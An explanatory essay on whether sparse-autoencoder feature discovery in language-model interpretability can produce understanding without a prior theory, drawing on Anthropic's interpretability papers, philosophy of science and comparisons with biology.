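# Can unsupervised feature discovery produce understanding of AI models without a prior theory?

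## What is unsupervised feature discovery, and what does "without a theory" mean?

Unsupervised feature discovery uses an algorithm to split the recorded internal activity of a trained neural network into thousands or millions of parts. "Unsupervised" means that nobody tells the algorithm which parts to look for. Researchers try to work out afterwards what each part does. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do by the computations inside them. The best-known tool for unsupervised feature discovery is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a few parts at a time.

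Researchers work this way partly because a model's activity can have too many parts to guess at in advance. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) split the activity at one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, into as many as 34 million parts. No research group could write down a guess about each one beforehand, and many of the guesses would be wrong. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) give the example of a small network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2, using a method built on Fourier transforms that researchers understood only in retrospect. An SAE lets researchers skip the guessing, but that leaves open whether they end up with an explanation of how the model works or a catalogue that still needs a theory.

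### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Researchers can see every number, but the raw lists are opaque to a human reader (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

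The obvious thing to study first is the neuron, a single computing unit whose output is one number in such a list. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they learn very little from seeing that it is active.

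The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents and uses, such as the text being in Korean. A layer of 512 neurons can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can have many more that are nearly at right angles. If each feature takes one of these directions, the features interfere with one another slightly, and the interference is tolerable as long as only a few are present at once. Each neuron then carries a share of many features, so its activity looks jumbled.

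Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the toy example of a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires in only one context, the network predicts that word perfectly but guesses among three words in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires in two contexts, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training favours the neuron that fires in two contexts because its loss is lower. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other causes, including features that are orthogonal to each other but not aligned with the neurons.

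In October 2026, Cammarata challenged the standard account in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field, himself included, misread its early evidence. He thinks most neurons have one main function that spreads by association, as when a neuron for the letters "iy" comes to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". His colleagues at the start-up Goodfire then reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) that most neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have one function or one that dominates, though some are genuinely polysemantic. Their written descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire, but the test was easy because the comparison was with random text. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to the news story *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post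 claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). If Cammarata is right, researchers can do without SAEs. They would still have a vast number of unlabelled neurons to understand (Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to describe theirs), so the question of whether this requires a prior theory would remain.

### From activations to a diagram

Researchers first run the model over a large body of text and save the activations from one place inside it. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues recorded activations halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features.

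Then they train the SAE. It converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, one for each of its units, called latents. Each latent has a direction, and the SAE rebuilds the activation by adding up these directions, each scaled by its latent's number. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt copy and activity in the latents, so nearly all latents stay at zero on any given token. In the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the copies captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Anthropic's papers call the latents "features", which suggests that each one matches something the model represents and uses, but a latent may not.

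One latent from the smallest of those SAEs, number 1M/1013764, shows how researchers work out what a latent represents after finding it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* examined latents that activate on computer code and found that this one fired on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a short Python function. It also fired on the same bug in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on English walking directions that contained the same misspelling, which suggested that it did not detect typos in general. Within code, it responded to more than typos, including division by zero and invalid input to a function. The researchers concluded that it represents a broad variety of coding errors, and they suspected that many other latents represent errors too.

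Nobody can examine millions of latents that closely, so language models do most of the naming. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic procedure. A language model reads some texts that strongly activate a latent and some that don't, then proposes a concept that the first group shares. A language model then marks which other texts contain that concept, and the name's score measures how well those marks match the latent's activity.

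Names obtained in this way are most accurate when the latent is most active. For a latent that responds to Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues found that 98% of the tokens were Arabic when it was strongly active and 25% when it was barely active. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade about a thousand activations of a "Golden Gate Bridge" latent and found the same decline. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to that name, arguing that most of the text that activates the latent has nothing to do with the bridge. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats every such description as a hypothesis that needs testing on examples that could prove it wrong.

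The evidence so far shows only what activates a latent. To learn whether a latent affects the model's output, researchers change its value and observe the result. When the team set the code-error latent to three times its maximum on a correct piece of code, Claude 3 Sonnet produced an error message for a nonexistent error. When they set it to a strongly negative value on the code with the misspelling, the model gave the answer the program would have returned without the bug. When they also added another prompt marker at the end, the model rewrote the function correctly.

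This is better evidence than the names are. As Bricken and colleagues point out, an SAE learns from activations alone and receives no information about their effects on the output, so training did not build in a match between the two. But the experiment set the latent to three times its recorded maximum, so it shows only what the direction can do to the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for further evidence before anyone draws conclusions about how the model handles a bug without intervention.

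A single latent also leaves out the steps between the misspelling and the error message. Attribution graphs are meant to fill in such steps by showing which latents influenced which others on one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, made using a relative of the SAE with 30 million latents. One prompt was an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for "capital" to produce "Austin". There was also a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They had grouped the latents by hand, and they report satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

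### Starting from a concept instead

The older and simpler way to look inside a model is to decide first what to look for. To find out whether Claude 3 Sonnet registers coding errors, a researcher could collect a few thousand snippets of code, label each as correct or faulty, run them through the model, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds on new snippets, the activations contain this information, although the model may not use it.

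A probe detects only the concept it was trained to detect, so it could not have revealed coding errors to someone who had not thought to look for them. Sharkey and colleagues describe concept-based work and reverse engineering as opposite approaches, since the first looks for the components that fill a given role and the second looks for the roles of given components. Peng and colleagues distinguish the two by whether concepts are inputs or outputs, and use this distinction to explain why SAEs have a mixed reputation. In most of the tests where SAEs lost to simple baselines, researchers had chosen the concept beforehand, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The successes they cite came from open questions, such as which concepts predict that readers will click on a headline.

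### Three things "theory" can mean

Someone who says that SAEs work without a theory may be denying any of three things.

One is a specific hypothesis, which is a guess made before looking about what this model contains or how it does this task. Nobody had to guess in advance that "Claude 3 Sonnet represents coding errors in the same way across programming languages". The guesses about Python and about typos came after the SAE had returned the latent. The Dallas example is a less clear case, because Lindsey and colleagues began with two specific hypotheses: that the model really takes two steps, or that it has memorised a shortcut. They then used the latents to test them.

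Domain theory is general knowledge of the thing studied, such as how networks compute. In the code-error case, the team used it to choose the middle of the model, where they believed abstract features lie, and to choose code, which allows precise statements about what is correct. They also needed to know some programming. Without it, a misspelt variable and a division by zero would seem unrelated, and the latent would look as jumbled as the neuron for citations and Korean. Peng and colleagues allow for such prior knowledge in their definition of an "unknown" concept. The researcher may know the concept well but not know that it answers the question at hand.

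Method assumptions are what an algorithm must presuppose about its data to return an answer. For the SAE, they include the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that activations are sums of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Templeton and colleagues say that their approach rests on this hypothesis and on superposition. In the natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, one copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and another copy turns the description back into an activation. This method has no list of directions, and it replaces the assumption about sums with the assumption that prose can carry what matters in the activation.

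Separating these senses gives two versions of the claim that unsupervised discovery can explain a model. The strong thesis is that it can produce understanding without a specific hypothesis, domain theory or method assumptions. The modest thesis is that it can do so without a specific hypothesis, but with domain theory and method assumptions. The phrase "nobody told the algorithm what to find" rules out only a specific hypothesis, but it can sound like a denial of all three, which makes it easy to mistake the modest thesis for the strong one. Templeton and colleagues cannot be defending the strong thesis, because they start from two hypotheses. Peng and colleagues come close to the modest thesis, but they claim the discovery of concepts, which falls short of understanding.

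The two theses also need different kinds of test. A sound argument that every algorithm assumes something about its data would refute the strong thesis. Testing the modest thesis means looking for actual cases in which researchers found the parts first, without guessing in advance what they would be, and then built an explanation that held up.

### Why biology is the comparison

That record is short for language models, since the first SAE results date from 2023. Biology has run hypothesis-free programmes for over two decades, long enough to see how they turned out. Its "omics" branches measure all of one kind of molecule at once, as proteomics does with proteins, and a genome-wide association study scans variants across the whole genome for those that go with a trait. Like users of SAEs, biologists who work this way end up with a very long list of parts and patterns that somebody has to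 explain. Lindsey and colleagues compare their tools to the microscope and say that descriptive science contributed to many of biology's conceptual breakthroughs. Language models are easier to experiment on, however. As Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* notes, researchers can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input. A biological programme that failed because the decisive experiment was impossible is therefore weak evidence about language models. But such programmes can also fail because people read too much into patterns among millions of measurements, and anyone with 34 million latents can make the same mistake.

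## What would count as understanding a model?

Someone could have complete information about a neural network without understanding it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares a person with this information to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of a body. If complete information is not enough for understanding, a very long list of latents may not be enough either.

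### Four grades of understanding

Philosophers of science disagree about what an explanation is, but their accounts fit onto a four-grade scale: a catalogue, causal knowledge, a mechanism and a theory. The Dallas prompt, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin", can illustrate all four grades.

A catalogue of a model's parts would record that some latents become active for Dallas, some for Texas and some for the idea of a capital, and how well each latent's name predicts its activity on new text. With a good catalogue, researchers can see that Texas latents are active on a prompt that never mentions Texas, but they cannot tell whether that activity contributes to the answer.

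Causal knowledge is knowing what happens when someone changes part of the model. Swapping the Texas latents for California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento", so these latents affect the answer. A person could know this without knowing how they affect it, much as doctors knew that aspirin relieves headaches long before anyone knew why.

A mechanism is how the parts and their organisation produce the behaviour, step by step. In this example, it is the route from Dallas through Texas to "Austin", together with the more direct path. Researchers who know the mechanism can predict the results of other experiments, such as suppressing the "capital" latents while leaving the "Texas" latents unchanged.

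A theory covers models that nobody has examined yet. It would explain why training on text makes a network look up the state before the capital, why the direct path also exists, and which of the two to expect in the next model. Such a theory is a result of research, whereas domain theory is what researchers know when they start, although one project's result can be the next one's starting point. *The Opacity of Descent* argues that this kind of prediction is fundamentally difficult because researchers can give reasons for their choice of architecture and training objective but cannot foresee what kind of solution training will find. If that is right, a theory will have to be built from mechanisms that researchers find after training, and it may never predict much.

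### Is a general theory necessary?

Carl Hempel, writing with Paul Oppenheim in 1948, made general laws part of the definition of explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, summarise the account: an explanation is a sound deductive argument with at least one general law among its premises. A balloon swells near a stove because all gases expand when heated at constant pressure, and the stove is heating the gas in the balloon. A law has to be more than a true statement about every case. All the members of a particular school board might be bald, but only by coincidence. (Hempel also argued that nobody can collect facts without a hypothesis, which is a separate claim about how research begins.)

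By this definition, the Dallas mechanism explains nothing until someone finds a law that covers it, because a description of how one network finishes one sentence is not a law, even if interventions show that it is not a coincidence.

The best-known objection concerns a flagpole. With the sun at 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. We can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow's length, but only the first deduction explains its conclusion. The example shows that a law and a valid deduction are not enough for an explanation, though explanations may still need laws. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) describes how later accounts turned from deduction to the factors responsible for an outcome.

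James Woodward's account does allow that. For Woodward, an explanation tells us how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different. The test is an intervention, real or imagined. Lengthening the pole lengthens the shadow, but altering the shadow with a second lamp does not change the pole. The relationship has to hold over some range of interventions, but it need not be universal. Causal knowledge therefore already explains something, so the "Sacramento" result counts as an explanation. The range still matters, because an extreme setting, as in the code-error experiment, may reveal a relationship that plays no part in how the model ordinarily works.

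Mechanist philosophers ask for more than a list of dependencies. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a final one. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen define it as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) traces mechanistic interpretability to this tradition and concludes that the field's current tasks, such as finding the parts that do one job, fall short of a holistic understanding of networks.

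Mechanists see little need for universal laws, which Machamer and colleagues say have few applications, if any, in neurobiology or molecular biology. Biologists in these fields often use "theory" to mean a set of abstract descriptions of mechanisms, each with a limited scope. For example, the scheme in which DNA makes RNA and RNA makes protein holds for most protein synthesis in most species, but some viruses make protein directly from RNA, and others first copy RNA into DNA and back. Biologists can state the general scheme and its exceptions without any law. Interpretability researchers could extend the Dallas mechanism in the same way, to other cities and then to other models.

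Mechanists hold, however, that every arrow in a diagram should stand for a known activity. If nobody can say what the activity is, Machamer and colleagues call the diagram a sketch. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of protein synthesis that showed where it happens and where the energy comes from, but had no step for putting the amino acids in order. James Watson's 1954 diagram included such a step, in which RNA had holes of different shapes and each amino acid fell into the hole that fitted it. This was plausible but wrong. DNA sequences differ greatly between species, but the RNA in ribosomes, which is most of a cell's RNA, turned out to be very similar across species. It was therefore unlikely to have enough different holes to order the amino acids of so many proteins. Biologists later found that a separate messenger RNA carries the order, and that its bases pair with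 those of the small RNAs that deliver the amino acids.

Watson's holes show that an explanation can be easy to follow and false. The path from Dallas through Texas to Austin would be just as easy to follow if the model worked in some other way. The swap to California is a reason to believe the model takes that path. The graph is still a sketch wherever an arrow shows that one latent influenced another but not what the network did in between.

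The philosopher Henk de Regt argues in *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values* that scientists understand a phenomenon by basing their explanation on an intelligible theory, meaning one they have the skills to use. According to *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can reason qualitatively about its consequences without an exact calculation. This definition rules out understanding without a theory, but the theory does not have to be true. In *Scientific understanding* (2015), de Regt accepts idealised and even fictional theories as long as scientists can use them to predict how a system will behave.

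The linear representation hypothesis could be such a theory. Someone who thinks of activations as sums of feature directions can predict, without computing anything, that subtracting the Texas direction and adding the California direction should push the answer towards Sacramento. De Regt's account is therefore compatible with the modest thesis, which allows domain theory, but not with the strong thesis, which excludes it. Hempel's account is harder for both theses to satisfy because it also requires a law. Woodward and the mechanists allow understanding without a general theory, but neither account implies that researchers who know nothing about networks could find the right parts.

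A mechanism is the fairest standard for the modest thesis. Under a lower standard, a catalogue and a few striking interventions would count as an explanation of how a model works. Much of molecular biology would fail a standard that required a theory built on universal laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, however, that the field depends on a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Where it is false, no method will find a mechanism that people can follow, with or without a prior theory.

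### Understanding the model or understanding the world

Philosophers have also argued about whether scientists can learn from a network they do not understand. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that they can. In her view, the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it models.

Her simplest example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a board, and a coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The coins end up segregated, which shows how mild preferences could divide a city. To claim that such preferences did divide an actual city, researchers need evidence about why people there moved, not knowledge of how a computer runs the simulation.

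Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles, and doctors can learn from it because they already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. Another predicts diseases from medical records. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because routine check-ups include the test for it, which suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. The third guesses sexual orientation from photographs. Given five pictures of each person, it could tell which of two men was gay 91% of the time, and which of two women 83% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones in the womb, but the network also tracked grooming and the conventions of dating photos. Opacity therefore cannot explain why people can learn more from some of these networks than from others.

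Critics reply that this holds only for a weak sense of understanding, and fails if understanding requires an explanation. A more pessimistic view is that deep learning models have too little conceptual content to explain anything by themselves. In the equation for a swinging weight on a spring, each symbol stands for something, such as friction. Scientists give meaning to a trained network's inputs and outputs, but the millions of numbers in between are just settings that training adjusted. A network can therefore find a real pattern that scientists have no concepts for, which leaves a gap between discovering the pattern and explaining it.

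The two views have more in common than they seem to, because both require knowledge from outside the network. Interpretability researchers are trying to supply some of what the pessimist finds missing by working out what the numbers between input and output do. Posner and colleagues stress that interpretability explains the model, so success would still not explain the world. Someone could perfectly understand one of the networks they cite, which predicted planetary orbits accurately without having learned Newtonian mechanics, and learn no physics from it.

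Interpretability researchers want to know how the model itself works, and Sullivan grants that opacity can prevent people from understanding this. Her argument therefore still leaves them a reason to look inside the network. Her point about evidence also applies to their tools, because an attribution graph is itself a model of a network. Until researchers test it with interventions, the graph shows only how the network could produce "Austin", just as Schelling's board shows only how a city could become segregated.

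### Scoring the methods

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate interpretability methods on several philosophical standards they call explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. SAEs get a middling mark on giving causal, step-by-step explanations, while circuit analysis, which looks for the parts of a network that carry out one task, gets a good mark. Both get the lowest mark on whether their explanations appeal to general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also find that most methods neglect unification, the explanation of many observations by the same means.

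The paper scores how well an explanation ties observations together by dividing the probability it gives to all the observations jointly by the product of the probabilities it gives to each one alone, then taking the logarithm. Suppose one explanation says that a single component finds the state for every city and has an even chance of working. The model then gets Dallas and Oakland both right or both wrong. The probability of two right answers is 1/2, the product of the separate probabilities is 1/4, and the score is log 2. A rival explanation, like a catalogue with a separate entry for every city, gives each city its own component with an independent even chance of working. The joint probability is then also 1/4, so the score is zero.

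Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be hard to vary, so that any small change makes them worse. They score an explanation by the logarithm of accuracy minus complexity, and it passes if no small edit raises the score. They doubt that SAEs pass. Some latents affect the output so little that researchers could change their values without making the explanation much worse, and researchers also tend to add more latents without a clear justification.

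They find compact proofs the most promising method. A compact proof turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee that the model achieves at least a certain accuracy. A faithful explanation allows a shorter proof and a tighter guarantee. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees this way for much larger models, so work on models like Claude cannot yet meet this standard.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the field should look for general laws. They compare researchers who count and sort a model's features to a biologist who names every species of beetle in an ecosystem but learns nothing about how the species evolved or interact. They add that sciences that seek laws have tended to progress faster. Molecular biology fits that claim poorly, because it made much of its progress by finding mechanisms of limited scope. The beetle comparison is fair to a mere list of features, but a mechanism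 does show how the parts interact. Parts that a model reuses across many tasks can also unify explanations without a law.

Researchers also disagree about whether a network has one correct explanation. In their other paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it does, and they call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer, so matching the outputs is not enough. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether there is a single true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without treating one level as the real one, and the best way to divide a network may likewise depend on whether someone wants to control its outputs or detect deception.

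This seems right about levels of detail, but it does not make every explanation acceptable. *Evaluating Explanations* cites two research teams that studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms for how the model solves it, so at most one can be right. Williams and colleagues recommend paying more attention to behaviour, including on unusual inputs and where a model fails, because different algorithms can behave differently there.

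## Can any analysis of data do without theory?

Researchers who train an SAE gather billions of activations first and look for explanations afterwards. Philosophers have argued about this order for four centuries. In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed finding causes by exclusion. A researcher collects cases where an effect occurs and cases where it does not, then rules out every candidate cause that fails to match. John Stuart Mill later developed similar, explicit methods. The best known is the method of difference, in which a researcher compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one. If the effect occurs in only one of them, that respect is causally relevant. According to Pietsch, in *Aspects of theory-ladenness in data-intensive science*, many people saw Bacon's approach as the foundation of modern science until the end of the nineteenth century, but it has not been very popular since.

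### Hempel's case against collecting facts first

In *Scientific Inquiry*, Hempel argues against a view of science he calls narrow inductivism. It describes an ideal scientist with superhuman powers who records all the facts, sorts them without any hypothesis, draws generalisations from them and then tests those. Hempel argues that such a scientist would never finish the first step, since "all the facts" include the shape of every grain of sand. Collecting only the relevant facts would still require a hypothesis, he argues, because a fact can be relevant to a hypothesis but not to a problem alone.

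His example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician in Vienna who wanted to know why childbed fever killed so many women in one maternity division of his hospital. In 1844 it killed 8.2% of the mothers there, compared with 2.3% in the division next door. One conjecture was that the priest terrified patients when he walked through the wards with a bell-ringing attendant to reach the dying. To test this, Semmelweis needed to know what happened when the priest took another route, and handwashing was irrelevant to that test. Then a colleague died of a similar illness after a scalpel wound during an autopsy. Semmelweis began to suspect that doctors and students carried matter from corpses on their hands, which made handwashing relevant. He made the students disinfect their hands, and in 1848 the death rate fell to 1.27%.

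Hempel thinks the same holds for sorting data. Semmelweis could have grouped the women by age, diet or address and learned nothing. The useful grouping was by whether someone with contaminated hands had examined them, and nobody would group patients that way without already suspecting contamination.

This proves less than Hempel claims. Semmelweis could tell from the problem itself that he should look at the differences between the two divisions. When he rerouted the priest and the deaths continued, he ruled out a cause by Mill's methods. He needed some domain theory, an idea of what can matter in childbirth, but a clerk with no suspicions about the cause could have noted that medical students trained in one division and midwives in the other. That was the right difference, though the clerk would not have known why it mattered. An official commission blamed the students in 1846, but for examining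 women too roughly.

Hempel's argument that a mechanical rule can't produce new concepts is harder to answer. A rule can fit a curve to the length of a copper rod at several temperatures. But the curve relates only length and temperature, and somebody has already assumed that the length depends on temperature alone. The same routine fails for a gas, whose volume also depends on pressure. Torricelli explained how high pumps lift water by proposing that we live under a sea of air whose weight pushes the water up. No such rule could produce that explanation from records of the heights, because the records don't contain the concept of a sea of air.

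Training an SAE is closer to fitting the curve than to coming up with the idea of a sea of air. The SAE returns directions in the same space as the activations, and its designers assumed that activations are sums of directions. People supplied the concept "coding error" after looking at examples; it wasn't in the SAE's output. Language models now do most of this naming, so Hempel was too pessimistic if he meant that no machine could propose a concept that the data lack. But those models learned their concepts from a huge amount of human writing, so they are a poor example of working without prior knowledge.

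### Anderson's claim

Anderson (2008), the editor of *Wired*, stated the opposite view in its most extreme form. In *The End of Theory*, he argued that every scientific model is a simplification and therefore wrong somewhere, and that scientists had relied on models only because they had no alternative. With enough data, they could stop using models, because "correlation is enough" and algorithms could find patterns without any hypothesis about what the data might show.

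One of his examples was Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from seawater and air and discovered thousands of unknown species. Anderson admits that Venter could tell us almost nothing about them, so by the standards of the previous section, Venter had produced a catalogue. Compiling it also took theory, because identifying a new species from an unfamiliar sequence requires knowing how DNA varies within and between species.

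Correlations also arise by accident. A blogger who replied under the same title, *The End of Theory* (2008), objected that without constraints in the statistical models, the patterns would be mere coincidences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Research and Big Data* reports a mathematical version of this objection from Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo, who argue that any very large database must contain arbitrary correlations simply because of its size. If someone compares a million random latents with one property of a text and accepts any match that chance would produce once in a thousand tries, about a thousand latents will pass. Collecting more examples weeds out these accidental matches, although new ones appear when more things are measured.

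Anderson's better example was Google, which ranked web pages by counting links and translated between languages without any theory of either. Domenico Napoletani, Marco Panza and Daniele Struppa, who write on the philosophy of mathematics, defend a more careful version of this idea called "agnostic science", in which researchers forecast well but give up on understanding. Language models support their view, since they learned to translate from text rather than from linguists' theories. But nobody can yet explain in much detail how the models do it, so Anderson's method has left the models to be explained as well as language.

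### A limited defence of induction

Pietsch agrees that a science with no theory at all is absurd, but he thinks critics who merely repeat that all research depends on some theory have missed a real change. He asks which theory particular algorithms need, and examines two widely used ones. Both rely on a kind of reasoning that descends from Mill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it variational induction because it works by varying conditions and watching the effect.

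Suppose someone wants to know what makes a lamp light up. Each evening they record whether it is plugged in, whether its switch is on and whether the curtains are drawn. On the first two evenings the lamp is plugged in and the curtains are open. The lamp lights on the first evening, when the switch is on, but not on the second, when it is off, so the switch matters. On the third evening the conditions are the same as on the first, except that the curtains are drawn. The lamp lights again, so the curtains do not matter. On two more evenings the lamp is unplugged and stays dark whether the switch is on or off, so the switch matters only when the lamp is plugged in. Pietsch therefore treats every such result as relative to a background and warns that it may not hold in another.

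A classification tree, the simpler of his two algorithms, automates this. The three conditions can combine in eight ways, and the lamp lights in two of them, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether it is lit. The algorithm picks the condition that removes the most uncertainty. The curtains remove none. The switch removes 0.31 bits, because the lamp never lights with the switch off and lights half the time with it on. The plug removes the same amount. The algorithm divides the cases by the switch, then divides the switched-on cases by the plug. It returns the rule that the lamp lights when it is both plugged in and switched on, without anyone specifying how the conditions combine.

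The rule is trustworthy only if somebody has good reason to believe four things:

- The list includes every condition that might matter. Without the plug on it, the lamp would seem to fail at random.
- The background stays the same, with no power cuts.
- The categories are suitable. A record of whether the owner was at home might yield a rule that holds for this owner and nobody else.
- The evenings cover the relevant combinations. If the owner always draws the curtains when turning on the lamp, the curtains predict the light as well as the switch does.

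Pietsch's other algorithm, locally weighted regression, predicts quantities. Ordinary linear regression assumes that the data follow a straight line and finds its slope and height. Locally weighted regression keeps all the data and fits a new line around each point where someone wants a prediction, so it can follow curves of very different shapes. It still needs a rule for how much nearby points count, but researchers can often choose one by testing its predictions on data they held back.

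In both cases Pietsch finds theory in the framing of the question, which he calls external, but very little in the resulting causal structure, which he calls internal. This is a good reply to Hempel, because the algorithm finds a structure that nobody guessed, while people contribute knowledge of what to measure.

Pietsch's argument defends SAEs less well. His algorithms predict an outcome from a list of conditions, both specified by people, and they require suitable categories at the start. An SAE is given neither an outcome nor a list, and its users hope it will produce the categories. His argument fits the next stage better, when researchers change some latents and leave the rest alone. Swapping Texas for California in the Dallas prompt applied the method of difference. But if the "Texas" latents also carried some other information, the swap changed two things at once.

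### Building a model and using it

Termine, Ratti and Facchini go further than Pietsch in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*. They call a step in building a model "theory-indifferent" if nobody needs domain theory to carry it out, and they take domain theory to include a field's vocabulary and background assumptions as well as its laws and models. They think most of machine learning is theory-indifferent in this sense.

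Termine and colleagues compare machine learning with a standard model of epidemics, which divides a population into people who can catch a disease, people who have it and people who have recovered or died. Its equations describe how fast people move from one group to the next, and nobody could write them without ideas about how infection spreads. But an engineer who has trained an image network to spot Alzheimer's disease in brain scans could retrain it to spot arthritis in knee scans without learning anything about brains or knees. The people who produce the scans do have theories, and some of that theory gets into the network through the data. Termine and colleagues call this "theory-infection" and consider it harmless to their claim, because nobody uses that theory to train the network. They concede that scientists need domain theory to do anything useful with the finished model.

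Part of this is true by definition, because Termine and colleagues place the collection and labelling of data before model-building begins, so the doctors who diagnosed the patients do not count as builders. They also judge a model by how accurately it predicts cases similar to those it learned from. Their argument rests entirely on a resemblance between machine learning models and what philosophers call phenomenological models, which fit the observations and predict well but do not explain. If they are right, people can build good predictors without domain theory, but it doesn't follow that people can find mechanisms that way.

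SAE training is theory-indifferent about the subject matter of the text, since the same code runs on activations from legal contracts and from chemistry papers. But Termine and colleagues leave engineering knowledge out of "theory" because they have fields like medicine in mind. In interpretability, the object of study is itself a neural network, so knowledge of how networks compute is domain theory. SAEs rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which is also a claim about the network being studied. An engineer can ignore whether the hypothesis is true and still get an SAE that reconstructs activations well, but a researcher who wants to explain the model has to consider whether it is true.

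### Andrews's two case studies

Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that theory-free learning is impossible and that believing in it makes science worse. The argument for impossibility starts from David Hume's point that no number of past sunrises guarantees another. Because induction always goes beyond the observed cases, it needs something besides observations. Machine learning is a form of induction, so it needs theoretical input too.

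Andrews supports this with the no-free-lunch theorems, a set of results from the mathematics of learning. Suppose an algorithm has data on the lamp from three evenings and has to predict whether it will light on a fourth, under new conditions. In half of all conceivable worlds that match the first three evenings, the lamp lights on the fourth. If all these worlds are equally likely, no algorithm can do better than a coin toss. To do better, it has to treat some worlds as more likely than others, such as those in which similar evenings turn out alike.

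The theorems show that some assumption is necessary. That is enough to refute the strong thesis, which rules out even the assumptions built into a method. But an assumption such as "similar evenings turn out alike" is hardly a theory of lamps. Andrews uses "theory" for both domain knowledge and any prior conception of the subject, and concludes that domain expertise is crucial. The theorems don't establish that conclusion, so support for it has to come from examples.

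AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system, successfully predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its designers used biology and chemistry throughout. They gave it the aligned sequences of related proteins, because amino acids that tend to change together are likely to touch in the folded protein. They built the network around relationships between pairs of amino acids, and during training they penalised shapes that violated the geometry of chemical bonds. They could judge its success because experimenters had determined the true shapes of the test proteins.

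Andrews's example of failure is single-cell transcriptomics, which measures how active each gene is in individual cells. A popular procedure takes measurements of thousands of genes in up to millions of cells, compresses them to a few dozen dimensions, and then uses t-SNE or UMAP to reduce them to a two-dimensional picture. Researchers look for clusters of cells in the picture, and advocates of the procedure recommend it as free of human bias. In 2021 Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested the approach on an artificial shape with a known structure. The original shape was unrecognisable in the picture, which also showed groups that did not exist. They recommend deciding in advance which features of the data the picture has to preserve.

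This comparison would not satisfy Mill, because the two cases differ in more than their use of theory. AlphaFold learned from proteins with known shapes, whereas nobody knew the correct grouping of the cells. Termine and colleagues also discuss AlphaFold, and reply that it shows theory can help, which they never denied. Chari and Pachter needed a case with a known answer to find the distortion, but they did not need a theory of cells.

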